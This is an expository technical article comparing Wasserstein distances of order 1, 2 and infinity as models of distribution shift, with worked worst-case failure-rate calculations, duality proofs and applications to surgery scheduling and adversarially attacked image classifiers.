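# Wasserstein distances of order 1, 2 and infinity, and the adversary each one represents

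## What the order of a Wasserstein distance means

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It treats each distribution as a pile of sand and measures the work needed to reshape one pile into the other, so its simplest version is also called the earth mover's distance. Engineers and machine-learning researchers use it to reason about uncertainty. They take a distribution they have measured, draw a ball of some radius around it, and work out how badly a system could do under any distribution inside the ball. This practice is part of distributionally robust optimization, a field that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

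There is a Wasserstein distance for each order p, where p is any number from 1 upwards or infinity. The order determines how far a single input may move. At order infinity, every input may move, but only a little. At order 1 or 2, the limit applies only to an average over all inputs, so a few may move a long way.

### Inputs as points on a sheet

We can picture a test set of 10,000 inputs as 10,000 dots on a sheet of paper, each carrying 0.01% of the probability. Together the dots make up the reference distribution P, from which we measure any shift. The inputs could be photographs or sensor readings, as long as we have a ground distance d(x, x′), a number for how different two inputs are. On paper, this is the length of the line between two dots. For images, it might be the largest change to any pixel.

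The shaded part of the sheet is the failure region, where the system fails. A dot's distance to failure, D, is the ground distance from the dot to the nearest shaded point. A dot inside the shading has D = 0.

Whether a classifier's answer is wrong depends on the correct label as well as the input. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) handles this by making the distance between inputs with different labels infinite, so probability can move only between inputs that share a label. The failure region consists of the pairs of input and label that the classifier gets wrong, which means each label has its own set of failing inputs.

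Suppose next that the dots move. A transport plan, also called a coupling, is a rule π for how much probability moves from each input to each other input. A dot can split, for example with half of its probability staying and the other half moving. The result is a new distribution Q, and the failure rate under Q is the share of its probability in the shaded region. Many plans lead from P to the same Q (two dots could swap places without changing Q), and the Wasserstein distance counts only the one that requires the least movement.

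### A budget for each input, or one budget for all

For a finite order the definition is

Wₚ(P, Q) = inf over π of ( E[ d(X, X′)ᵖ ] )^(1/p)

Here X is where a bit of probability starts under the plan π, X′ is where it ends, E is the average over all the probability, and "inf" is the lowest value over all plans. The distance of order p is the p-th root of the average of every distance moved raised to the power p, under the plan that makes the result smallest. Order 1 gives the average distance moved, and order 2 gives the root mean square, which gives long moves more weight.

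At order infinity the average disappears:

W∞(P, Q) = inf over π of ess sup d(X, X′)

The "ess sup", or essential supremum, is the largest distance moved, ignoring moves that carry no probability. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) gives a handier version: W∞ is at most r exactly when some plan moves no probability further than r. W∞ depends on the largest distance over which a nonzero amount of probability moves, regardless of how small that amount is.

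The ball of radius ε contains every distribution Q within distance ε of P. An adversary who can choose any Q in the ball has a budget that depends on the order of the distance. With order infinity, the budget applies to each input separately, so no dot can move further than ε. With a finite order p, the dots share a budget. The average of distance to the power p must be at most εᵖ, so one dot can move much further than ε if enough others move only a little. The adversary need not be a person or have any intent, and Kuhn and colleagues call the search for the worst distribution in the ball "nature's subproblem". The worst-case failure rate is the largest probability of the failure region under any distribution in the ball. For a classifier, Le and colleagues define robust accuracy as one minus that rate.

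Suppose all 10,000 dots start at a single point. If one shift moves every dot together by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 at every order. If a second shift moves 100 dots a distance of 1 and leaves the other 9,900 in place, the average distance is again 0.01, so the Wasserstein distance at order 1 is the same. But it is √0.01 = 0.1 at order 2 and 1 at order infinity. An adversary with a radius of 0.01 can therefore make the second shift at order 1, but would need ten times the radius at order 2 and a hundred times at order infinity.

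### Why the balls nest

The heap example is an instance of a general fact: the distance never shrinks as the order grows. The proof takes one line of algebra. Let p be smaller than q and fix any transport plan. The function that raises a number to the power q/p is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

( E[ dᵖ ] )^(q/p) ≤ E[ d^q ]

Taking the q-th root of both sides shows that the plan's cost at order p is at most its cost at order q. Since this holds for every plan, minimizing over plans gives W₁ ≤ W₂ ≤ W∞. Wₚ also tends to W∞ as p grows, which is why order infinity belongs to the family.

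The Wasserstein distance between two distributions never decreases as the order rises. For a given radius ε around P, the order-1 ball therefore contains the order-2 ball, which contains the order-infinity ball. The adversary can choose any distribution in its ball, so the worst-case failure rate can only stay level or rise as the order falls from infinity to 2 to 1.

The comparison between orders assumes equal radii, but the same radius means different things at different orders. An ε of 0.01 may cap how far every input moves or only an average of those distances, and the mathematics doesn't make the two caps equally plausible for a given threat. When the space of inputs is bounded, a radius at one order can sometimes be converted to a radius at another. If no two inputs lie more than 1 apart, an inequality in Peyré gives W₂ ≤ √W₁, so the order-1 ball of radius 0.01 fits inside the order-2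 ball of radius 0.1.

Order infinity allows no such translation. If a single dot in the heap moves a distance of 1, the shift measures 0.0001 at order 1 and 1 at order infinity. If the part that moves holds a smaller share of the probability, the order-1 distance falls further while the order-infinity distance stays at 1. A per-input budget would therefore have to let every dot in the heap go anywhere to cover even a very small shared budget, so a test with a generous per-input budget may not be a reliable substitute for a test with a shared one.

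### How much probability can move far

A shared budget lets some inputs move far, but how many? Suppose that a share s of the probability moves a distance t or more. Each bit of that share adds at least tᵖ to the total, so together they use up at least s·tᵖ. The whole budget is εᵖ. Hence s·tᵖ ≤ εᵖ, or

s ≤ (ε/t)ᵖ

This is Markov's inequality applied to the distance moved. The bound is tight whenever t is at least ε and the probability has somewhere to move at distance t. An adversary can then move exactly that share by t and leave the rest in place, and the resulting distribution is on the boundary of the ball. At order infinity, no probability can move further than ε.

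For ε = 0.01 the largest shares are as follows.

| Distance moved (t or more) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 25% | none |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | none |
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | none |

On the sheet of 10,000 dots, the bottom row means that the adversary can move a hundred dots at order 1, one dot at order 2, and none at order infinity. The top row is the same for all three orders because each adversary can move every dot by ε. The adversaries differ only in how many dots they can move farther than that. As p rises, the pth power of a ratio below 1 shrinks towards zero. At order 10, only about 0.1% of the dots can move 0.02 or more, so a high finite order comes close to capping how far every input can move.

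The argument is not new. Dłotko and Hellmer's *Bottleneck Profiles and Discrete Prokhorov Metrics for Persistence Diagrams* (2021) proves the same bound for diagrams that summarize the shape of a data set, where it limits the number of points moved instead of the share of probability. Gibbs and Su's survey *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002) uses Markov's inequality to relate the Wasserstein distance to the Prokhorov distance. Two distributions are within δ of each other in Prokhorov distance if one can be turned into the other by moving at most a share δ of the probability farther than δ. The row for t = 0.1 is an example of their result. If the order-1 distance is 0.01, at most 10% of the probability moves 0.1 or more, so the Prokhorov distance is at most 0.1.

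At a finite order, all moves share a budget, and a longer move uses more of it. Doubling the distance halves the share of inputs that can move that far at order 1 and quarters it at order 2, so even a small fixed share of inputs cannot move arbitrarily far.

The Lévy-Prokhorov ball lets a fixed share of the probability move any distance. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) builds it in two steps. First, all of the probability may move within a radius ε. Then a fraction ρ of it may move anywhere. The result is the order-infinity ball when ρ = 0 and a total variation ball when ε = 0. Total variation measures only how much probability has moved, not how far. No finite-order Wasserstein ball on an unbounded space matches either of these, because the distance it allows depends on the share that moves.

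### Two things that p is easily mistaken for

An "ℓ₂ attack" or "ℓ∞ attack" on an image classifier is named after a norm, which combines the changes within one image into a single size. The 2 or ∞ in the name is therefore not the order of a Wasserstein distance. The norm fixes the ground distance, while the order determines how the budget applies across images.

An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If every number changes by 8/255, the size of the change is about 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest change to any one number, and about 1.74 in the ℓ₂ norm, the ordinary Euclidean length. If a single number changes from 0 to 1, the size is 1 in both norms. Which of these two changes is larger therefore depends on the norm, whatever the order of the Wasserstein distance.

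Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, keep the two apart by calling p the "index of image-wise flexibility" and using another letter, r, for the "index of pixel-wise flexibility". They write each threat as a pair, such as (W∞, ℓ∞) or (W₂, ℓ₂). The two choices combine freely:

| Norm within an image | Order infinity across images | Order 2 across images |
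|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (largest pixel change) | No pixel in any image changes by more than ε | The root mean square, over images, of each image's largest pixel change is at most ε |
| ℓ₂ (Euclidean length) | Every image has a Euclidean allowance of ε, which a few pixels may use up | The root mean square, over images, of each image's Euclidean change is at most ε |

In practice, the order of the Wasserstein distance can differ from the norm used to compare images. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) uses the ℓ∞ distance between images and order 2 between distributions. An ordinary ℓ₂ attack has order infinity because it allows every image the same Euclidean change, and the 2 in its name refers only to the distance between images.

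The word "Wasserstein" can also mislead. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, apply the distance within a single image. They scale the pixel values to sum to one, which makes the picture a distribution of brightness over positions, and measure a change by the cost of moving brightness between pixels. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel. In their six-pixel example, sliding the picture one pixel to the right is a small change by this measure and a very large one in the ℓ∞ norm, while turning every pixel slightly greyer is the reverse.

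Wong and colleagues have chosen an unusual ground distance. Each dot is still one image, and each image still has its own allowance, so the order across images is infinity. Wong and colleagues note that earlier work by Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the Wasserstein distance to perturb the distribution of the data, whereas their own method perturbs each example. Later work has kept this usage. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also limits the distance between one image and its altered copy, and improves on the 2019 method, which had produced changes well short of the distance allowed. A result against "Wasserstein attacks" in this sense does not measure robustness to an adversary who can divide one allowance across a whole stream of images.

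### Which limit, and what failure rate

Researchers probably choose an order partly for convenience. Order 1 has a particularly simple theorem, which Peyré explains. If the system's loss changes by at most L per unit of ground distance, the worst average loss in the ball exceeds the ordinary average loss by at most ε·L. The theorem helps little with failure rates, because failure jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the shading and no finite L bounds that jump. One has to look instead at how far the dots are from that edge.

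The order that fits a threat depends on how the threat is limited, even if another order makes the algebra easier. If no input can move further than ε, order infinity describes the threat. If the only limit is on a total across inputs, a finite order may describe it, and the power p sets how steeply each input's contribution to that total rises with the distance it moves. So for any given threat one has to ask which of these limits holds and what failure rate follows from it.

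## A worked calculation of the worst-case failure rate at each order

To find the worst-case failure rate, we need only the radius and the distance to failure, D, for every input in the reference distribution. The positions of the inputs and the shape of the failure region matter only through D. For a small test set, we can do the calculation by hand.

### Ten inputs and a radius of 1

In this example, ten equally likely inputs are at distances 1, 2, ..., 10 from failure. None fails unless it is moved, so the ordinary failure rate is zero. The adversary has a radius of 1.

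At order infinity, no input can move further than 1. Only the nearest input can reach the failure region, so the worst-case failure rate is 10%.

At order 1, the average distance moved can be at most 1, so the ten inputs can move a total distance of at most 10. Moving the nearest input into the failure region takes a distance of 1, and moving the next three takes 2, 3 and 4, which brings the total to 10. Four of the ten inputs now fail, so the failure rate is 40%.

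At order 2, the average squared distance can be at most 1, so the total over the ten inputs can again be at most 10. Moving the two nearest inputs uses 1 and 4, which leaves 5. Moving the third would use 9, so the adversary moves only 5/9 of that input's probability and leaves the rest in place. The worst-case failure rate is therefore 2 5/9 inputs out of ten, or 25.6%.

| Distance to failure | Moved at order infinity | Cost at order 2 | Moved at order 2 | Cost at order 1 | Moved at order 1 |
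|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 1 | all | 1 | all |
| 2 | none | 4 | all | 2 | all |
| 3 | none | 9 | 5/9 | 3 | all |
| 4 | none | 16 | none | 4 | all |
| 5 to 10 | none | 25 to 100 | none | 5 to 10 | none |
| **Failure rate** | **10%** | | **25.6%** | | **40%** |

Higher orders fall between 25.6% and 10%. At order 3 the rate is 20.4%, and at order 10 it is 10.1%.

A transport plan deals in probabilities, so splitting an input means that the adversary alters it on only some of the occasions when it turns up. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, build the split with a biased coin, which here would come up "move" five times in nine. An adversary who cannot randomize would have to stop at a failure rate of 20%.

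The difference shrinks as the test set grows. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) proved in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, at least one such distribution splits the probability of at most one input. With 10,000 equally likely inputs, the split therefore accounts for less than 0.01 percentage points of the failure rate.

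### Why the nearest inputs go first

An adversary who wants failures gains nothing by moving an input that already fails, or by moving one only part of the way to the failure region or past the nearest failing point. So the adversary either leaves each bit of probability where it is or moves it exactly its own distance D.

Each unit of probability moved into failure adds the same amount to the failure rate but uses Dᵖ of the budget, where D is the distance moved. Suppose a plan moves an input at distance 6 and leaves an equally likely one at distance 2 behind. Moving the nearer one instead gives the same failure rate and frees 6ᵖ − 2ᵖ of the budget per unit of probability for moving other inputs. This difference is positive for every finite p, because raising two distances to the same power doesn't change which is larger. The worst-case adversary therefore moves the nearest inputs first at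 every finite order, and p affects only how far it gets before the budget runs out.

Computer scientists know this as the fractional knapsack problem. Someone fills a bag with goods that can be cut into pieces, and does best by starting with whatever gives the most value for its weight. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, put the worst-case error of a classifier in this form. If input i has probability pᵢ and the adversary moves an amount vᵢ of it, the problem is to

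maximize Σ vᵢ subject to Σ Dᵢᵖ vᵢ ≤ εᵖ and 0 ≤ vᵢ ≤ pᵢ

Each unit of probability that the adversary moves to a failing input adds the same amount to the failure rate and uses Dᵖ of the budget, where D is the distance from the original input to the nearest failing one. Inputs that already fail have D = 0, so they count toward the failure rate without using any of the budget.

In *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) wrote out the solution for a finite sample at order 1 and credited it to Blanchet and Murthy and to Gao and Kleywegt. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) still uses this solution, building its worst case by sorting the sample into points that are already unsafe, points worth moving, points too far away to be worth moving, and at most one point to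 split.

### The cut-off distance

Since the adversary works outward from the failure region, we can describe the whole plan with one number, the distance t at which the budget runs out. Write E[Dᵖ; D ≤ t] for the average of Dᵖ when every input beyond t counts as zero. This is what it costs to move everything within t. The general result is

worst-case failure rate = P(D ≤ t), where t solves E[Dᵖ; D ≤ t] = εᵖ

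If the budget is large enough to move everything, so that E[Dᵖ] ≤ εᵖ, the rate is 100%. At order infinity the cut-off is the radius ε, so the rate is P(D ≤ ε). *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) covers both the finite orders and order infinity.

On the sheet of dots from the previous section, this means spreading the shading outward by a distance t and counting the dots it covers. Blanchet and Murthy likewise describe the result as the ordinary probability of an inflated failure region. At order infinity the shading spreads by exactly ε. At a finite order p it spreads by at least ε, because moving every dot within t of the shading makes the average p-th power of the distance moved at most tᵖ, which cannot exceed the limit of εᵖ until t passes ε. In the ten-input example the cut-off t is 1 at order infinity,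 3 at order 2 and 4 at order 1.

The equation for t has an exact solution when the distances vary smoothly. In a finite test set the cost jumps from one input to the next, and the budget usually runs out partway through an input. We then take t to be the distance of that input and add the part that the adversary can afford:

rate = P(D < t) + ( εᵖ − E[Dᵖ; D < t] ) / tᵖ

For the ten inputs at order 2, this gives 0.2 + (1 − 0.5)/9 = 0.256, as before.

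In practice one can draw a sample of inputs, sort them by D and add up the costs until they reach the budget. D is hard to determine, because finding a failing point near an input shows only that D is no larger than the distance to that point. Overestimating D overstates the cost of moves, so the estimated worst-case rate is too low.

A failure region that excludes its own edge also causes a technical problem. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on every number except 0, with a reference distribution that puts all its probability on 0. The failure rate is zero, but any positive radius raises the worst case to 100%, because there are failing points arbitrarily close to 0. Blanchet and Murthy avoid the problem by assuming that the failure region includes its edge, and the formulas here rely on the same assumption.

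### From a failure rate back to a radius

Often the tolerable failure rate comes first, and the question is how large a radius the system can withstand. Chen and colleagues answer it at order 1. Their condition says that the worst-case rate stays at or below β exactly when moving the nearest share β of the inputs would use up the whole budget or more. At order p the smallest radius that reaches a rate β is therefore

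ε = ( β × average of Dᵖ over the nearest share β )^(1/p)

In finance, an average over the worst share of outcomes is called conditional value-at-risk, and much of the literature states the condition in those terms. Zhang and colleagues prove it for every finite order. The radii for the ten inputs are as follows.

| Failure rate to reach | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
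| 40% | 4 | 1.73 | 1 |
| 100% | 10 | 6.20 | 5.5 |

At order infinity, the radius in each row is the distance from the failure region to the farthest input that has to move. At finite orders, the radius also depends on the nearer inputs. Suppose the three nearest inputs were almost touching the failure region. The order-infinity radius for a 40% failure rate would still be 4, because the fourth input would still be at distance 4. The order-1 radius would drop from 1 to about 0.4, because three of the four inputs would barely have to move.

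### The dual, and a check on the ten inputs

The greedy plan gives a failure rate that an adversary can achieve. To prove that no other plan does better, we need an upper bound on the failure rate of every plan, which we can get from the dual optimization problem.

Fix any number λ ≥ 0 and any transport plan within the budget. Under the plan an input starts at X and ends at X′. The unused budget, εᵖ − E[d(X, X′)ᵖ], is zero or more, so adding λ times that amount to the failure rate cannot lower it:

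P(X′ fails) ≤ λεᵖ + E[ 1{X′ fails} − λ d(X, X′)ᵖ ]

The symbol 1{X′ fails} stands for 1 if the input fails where it ends up and 0 if it does not. Consider what the bracket can be for a single input. If the input ends in the failure region, it has travelled at least D, so the bracket is at most 1 − λDᵖ. If it ends anywhere else, the bracket is at most 0. Writing (…)₊ for "this number, or zero if it is negative", we get

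worst-case failure rate ≤ λεᵖ + E[ (1 − λDᵖ)₊ ]

The right-hand side no longer depends on the transport plan. The bound holds for every λ, so the tightest bound comes from the λ that minimizes the right-hand side.

That best bound turns out to be exact. Set λ = 1/tᵖ, where t is the cut-off distance. Every input at or beyond t then contributes zero, and the right-hand side becomes

εᵖ/tᵖ + P(D < t) − E[Dᵖ; D < t]/tᵖ

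This is the failure rate of the greedy plan, including the split input. The adversary can reach the bound, so the two must be equal:

worst-case failure rate = min over λ ≥ 0 of λεᵖ + E[ (1 − λDᵖ)₊ ]

We can check this on the ten inputs by trying several distances t, setting λ = 1/tᵖ for each, and computing the bound with ε = 1. For instance, at order 2 with t = 3, λ is 1/9. The two nearest inputs contribute 8/9 and 5/9, and the bound is 1/9 + 0.1 × (8/9 + 5/9) = 25.6%.

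| t tried | Bound at order 2 | Bound at order 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.5% | 55% |
| 3 | **25.6%** | 43.3% |
| 4 | 27.5% | **40%** |
| 5 | 32% | **40%** |
| 10 | 62.5% | 55% |

The smallest bounds match the greedy rates. At order 1 the minimum appears twice because the budget runs out exactly as the fourth input finishes moving, so any cut-off from 4 to 5 gives the same plan. Every other entry is a looser but still valid upper bound, so someone certifying a system can guess λ badly and still get a guarantee that holds.

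Blanchet and Murthy published this formula for a very general cost of movement. A few days later, Gao and Kleywegt independently published a version for distances raised to a power p. In *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2020), Xie works at order 1 and replaces λ with its reciprocal, which at that order is the cut-off distance.

The proof by Zhang and colleagues explains why a single number λ is enough. As the budget εᵖ grows, the worst-case failure rate rises along a curve that keeps getting flatter, because the adversary first moves the inputs that need the least budget, and each further one needs more. A curve of that shape is determined by its tangent lines, and λ is the slope of the tangent, the increase in failure rate per unit of a small addition to the budget. It acts as a penalty on movement. At order infinity the curve can rise in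 steps. In the ten-input example the rate is zero for any radius below 1 and jumps to 10% at 1, so there is no such slope to use, and Zhang and colleagues handle that order with a separate argument.

### When every input is equally far from failure

The size of the gap between the orders depends on how the distances to failure are distributed, as two simple cases show. In the first, every input is the same distance m from failure, and the radius ε is smaller than m.

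At order infinity, no input can reach the failure region, so the rate is zero. At a finite order p, the adversary can move the largest share of inputs that Markov's inequality allows, as in the previous section, so the rate is (ε/m)ᵖ. This is ε/m at order 1 and (ε/m)² at order 2.

*When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly* (Huang, Li and Mao, 2025) proves a version of this limit for a single starting point, giving the maximum distance that a given share of the probability can move. With radius ε, an adversary can move a share s as far as ε/s^(1/p) at order p. A share of one in a million can therefore move a million times the radius at order 1 and a thousand times the radius at order 2.

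Suppose we want a failure rate of at most one in a million. At order infinity, any radius below m works. At order 2 the radius can be at most m/1,000, and at order 1 at most m/1,000,000. Even order 6 allows only m/10. A high finite order resembles order infinity when the tolerable failure rate is 10%, but much less so when it is very small.

The same arithmetic rules out a certificate of zero failures at any finite order p. If some inputs are within a distance t of the failure region, the adversary can move a share (ε/t)ᵖ of the probability into it, or all of those inputs if they make up a smaller share. The worst-case failure rate is therefore above zero, however small the radius ε. The only exception is a system whose failures no input can reach, for example because the ground distance to every failing point is infinite.

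Ho-Nguyen and Wright give the exact worst-case failure rate for a finite test set at order 1. When the radius ε is small enough, this rate is the existing error rate plus ε/η, where η is the smallest distance to failure among the correctly classified inputs. In the ten-input example, a radius of 0.05 gives a rate of 5% at order 1. At order 2 the added term is (ε/η)², which gives 0.25%, and at order infinity the rate is zero.

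*Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (2019) applies the same fact to a problem with no adversary. It seeks the distribution in an order-1 ball that makes an observed data point as likely as possible, and solves the problem with the same greedy filling. Any radius above zero gives the point a positive probability, even if no sample landed on it.

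The order also affects which of two systems looks better. If one classifier has every input at distance 2 from failure and another has every input at distance 20, both have a worst-case rate of zero for a radius of 1 at order infinity. At order 1, their rates are 50% and 5%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that this difference carries over to training. For a small enough radius, minimizing the order-1 worst case selects the classifier with the largest margin η among those that make the fewest errors, whereas minimizing the order-infinity worst case can return any classifier whose margin exceeds ε.

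### When inputs lie right up to the edge

Real systems probably have some inputs very close to failure. In the second pattern the share of inputs within a distance t of failure is proportional to t, at least for small t:

P(D ≤ t) = ct

The constant c measures how densely the inputs crowd against the edge. At order infinity the rate is simply cε. At order p, moving everything within t costs the integral of c·uᵖ from 0 to t, which is c·tᵖ⁺¹/(p + 1). Setting this equal to εᵖ gives the cut-off, and multiplying the cut-off by c gives the rate:

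rate = ( (p + 1) cᵖ εᵖ )^(1/(p+1))

The worst-case failure rate is (3c²ε²)^(1/3) at order 2 and √(2cε) at order 1. If some inputs already fail, the adversary doesn't have to move them, so their share is added to the rate.

For c = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the rate is 0.01% at order infinity, 0.31% at order 2 and 1.41% at order 1. For example, if 10,000 inputs lie at distances 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003 and so on from failure, an adversary with a per-input budget can make one of them fail. With a shared budget, the adversary can make about 31 fail at order 2 and about 141 at order 1.

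Here is the same radius applied to both patterns, with m = 1 in the first and c = 1 in the second.

| Distances to failure | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input at distance 1 | 0 | 0.000001% | 0.01% |
| Share within t equal to t | 0.01% | 0.31% | 1.41% |

The failure rate varies as much down a column as across a row, and at order 2 it varies far more. One therefore cannot estimate the failure rate well from the order and the radius without also knowing how many inputs lie close to the edge.

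Crowding at the edge also makes small failure rates harder to guarantee. At order 1 the rate falls with the square root of the radius, so halving the rate means quartering the radius. With c = 1, a failure rate of one in a million requires a radius of 0.000001 at order infinity, about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at order 2 and 5 × 10⁻¹³ at order 1. The order 1 radius is so small that a one-in-a-million guarantee is probably unachievable in practice for such a system.

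### The same radius is a different budget at each order

Surgery scheduling illustrates the effect of changing the order while keeping the radius fixed. *A Robust Chance Constrained Approach to Surgery Scheduling* (Caserta, García Romero and Vaquero, 2026) offers two Wasserstein rules for deciding how much time to set aside for an operation, given how long past operations took. The order-infinity rule allows every past duration to have been up to ε minutes longer, while the order-1 rule limits only the average change.

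Suppose ten past operations took 90, 91, 92 and so on up to 99 minutes, and the Wasserstein radius is one minute. An operation fails if it overruns its slot. The slots below keep the worst-case overrun rate at a chosen level, and those for order 2 come from the formula above.

| Tolerable overrun rate | Order infinity | Order 2 | Order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 minutes | 102.2 minutes | 109 minutes |
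| 1% | 100 minutes | 109 minutes | 199 minutes |

At order infinity, a radius of one minute adds one minute to the slot. At order 1, with a tolerance of 1%, the same radius doubles the length of the slot, because the adversary can concentrate the whole radius on one operation in a hundred and make it last 100 minutes longer. Caserta and colleagues therefore advise setting the radius separately for each rule, for example by testing the rule on held-out data. Their own hospital trial used a third rule, based on the mean and variance of the durations.

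There is no fixed conversion between radii at different orders. In the ten-input example, a radius of 1 at order 1 gives the same worst-case failure rate as 1.73 at order 2 or 4 at order infinity. When inputs cluster at the edge with c = 1, a radius of 0.0001 at order 1 matches about 0.001 at order 2 and 0.014 at order infinity, which is 141 times the order-1 radius. When every input lies at distance m, no radius at order infinity matches an order-1 rate of 1%, because the order-infinity rate is either zero or 100%.

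## An image classifier attacked within a limit on every image

In the standard security test for image classifiers, the attacker may alter every image in the test set, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255 for each pixel value, about 3% of the range from dark to bright. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes the images that an attacker can make from x as the set of all x′ with

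‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The classifier withstands the attack on x only if it labels every image in this set correctly. An altered image that gets a wrong label is an adversarial example.

This threat is exactly an order-infinity ball whose ground distance is the largest change to any pixel, so the worst-case failure rate is P(D ≤ ε), as given in the previous section.

### Why the worst case is an average over single images

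Write ℓ(x) for the loss on an image x, and ℓ_ε(x) for the largest loss at any point within ε of x. Proposition 6.16 in Kuhn and colleagues is that

max of E_Q[ℓ] over all Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε = E_P[ℓ_ε]

In words, the worst average loss over the ball equals the average of each image's own worst loss.

No distribution in the ball has an expected loss above this value. For any Q in the ball, some transport plan from P to Q moves no probability further than ε, so any probability that starts at X ends at a point X′ within ε of X. The loss at X′ is at most ℓ_ε(X), the largest loss within ε of X. Averaging over the transport plan gives E_Q[ℓ] ≤ E_P[ℓ_ε].

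Some distribution in the ball attains an average loss of E_P[ℓ_ε]. To construct it, let ψ(x) be a point within ε of x where the loss is largest, and move every image x to ψ(x). No image moves further than ε, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball.

If the loss is 1 where the system fails and 0 elsewhere, then ℓ_ε(x) is 1 when there is a failing point within ε of x (D ≤ ε) and 0 otherwise. Its average is the failure rate, P(D ≤ ε).

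The proof requires a worst point to exist, so Kuhn and colleagues assume that the inputs form a closed and bounded set, as pixel values between 0 and 1 do, and that the loss is upper semicontinuous. For failure rates, the second condition means that the failure region includes its boundary.

Kuhn and colleagues get the upper bound from a dual problem. They put a penalty λ on any probability that moves further than ε, and let λ grow. For failure rates, λ = 1 is enough, because a failure adds only 1 to the loss and the penalty for moving further than ε is then just as large. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) starts from the limiting case, in which the penalty for moving an image is zero up to ε and infinite beyond it.

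In adversarial training, engineers attack each training image and train the network on the altered copy, which minimizes an approximation of ℓ_ε. Adversarial training is therefore a form of distributionally robust optimization at order infinity. It is approximate because finding the exact worst point is computationally intractable in general, as De Palma notes.

### What this assumes about the attacker

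The map ψ describes an attacker who can change every image, sees each one before choosing the change, and knows the classifier well enough to find the worst point nearby. The change can differ from image to image, so an attacker who had to add one fixed pattern to all of them could do no more damage, and would probably do less.

The attacker cannot transfer the unused part of one image's limit to another. Suppose the classifier fails on a picture of a cat once it is changed by 3/255, and on a picture of a ship once it is changed by 9/255. With a limit of 8/255 on each image, the attacker can make the classifier fail on the cat but not on the ship, even though 5/255 of the cat's limit is unused. With a shared budget of the same radius, at order 1 or 2, the attacker could make it fail on both.

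A limit on visible change has to apply to each picture separately because people judge pictures one at a time. If an inspector would notice a change of 40/255 in one picture, the attacker cannot hide it by leaving a thousand others untouched. Each alteration must also be small enough to keep the picture's label correct. If the classifier changes its answer for a picture of a cat, that counts as a mistake only if the picture still shows a cat.

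That argument supports the choice of order, but not the particular limit or ground distance. For instance, using the largest change to any pixel as the ground distance overstates how much the one-pixel slide from the first section changes an image.

### What Pydi and Jog prove

Researchers have defined adversarial risk, the failure rate under attack, in several ways that differ in detail. Pydi and Jog (2021), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, compare four of them for classifiers with two classes:

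- the share of inputs with a failing point within ε;
- the share of inputs with D ≤ ε;
- the highest failure rate an attacker can cause with a function that moves no input further than ε;
- the highest failure rate when each class's distribution may shift anywhere within an order-infinity ball of radius ε.

The definitions of the highest failure rate an attacker can cause, by failing points, by functions and by order-infinity balls, provably agree under very mild conditions on the failure region. A function also provably attains this maximum, so the attacker never needs to split an input between several altered versions, though it may need to at a finite order.

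Counting inputs with D ≤ ε can give a higher rate than the true worst case. Suppose that a system fails on every number strictly between 0 and 1, and that every input is −ε. Then D is exactly ε, but the attacker can move the input no further than 0, where the system still works. The true worst-case rate is therefore 0%, while P(D ≤ ε) is 100%. Pydi and Jog show that all four definitions agree in ordinary Euclidean space if the data have a density, because the probability that D is exactly ε is then zero.

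They also treat the attack as a game between the attacker and whoever designs the classifier. For two equally common classes, the lowest failure rate that any classifier can reach under attack is

½ (1 − s)

where s is the smallest share of probability that has to move further than 2ε to turn one class's distribution into the other's. The 2ε comes from midpoints. If a cat and a dog are within 2ε of each other, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where the classifier has to give both the same answer and gets one wrong. If 20% of the cats pair up with dogs in this way, s is 0.8 and no classifier can get below 10%.

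In Euclidean space, this game has an equilibrium. If the designer can divide the space in any way, an attacker who must commit to the altered distributions before seeing the classifier can do as much damage as one who chooses them afterwards. Real networks are more restricted, so the order of play may still matter for them.

### Current figures

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods. An ordinarily trained network on the leaderboard labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.0% of images attacked at 8/255. The leading network labels 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% of attacked images correctly. Its failure rate under attack is at least 26.29%, including 6.32 points from images it misclassifies even without an attack.

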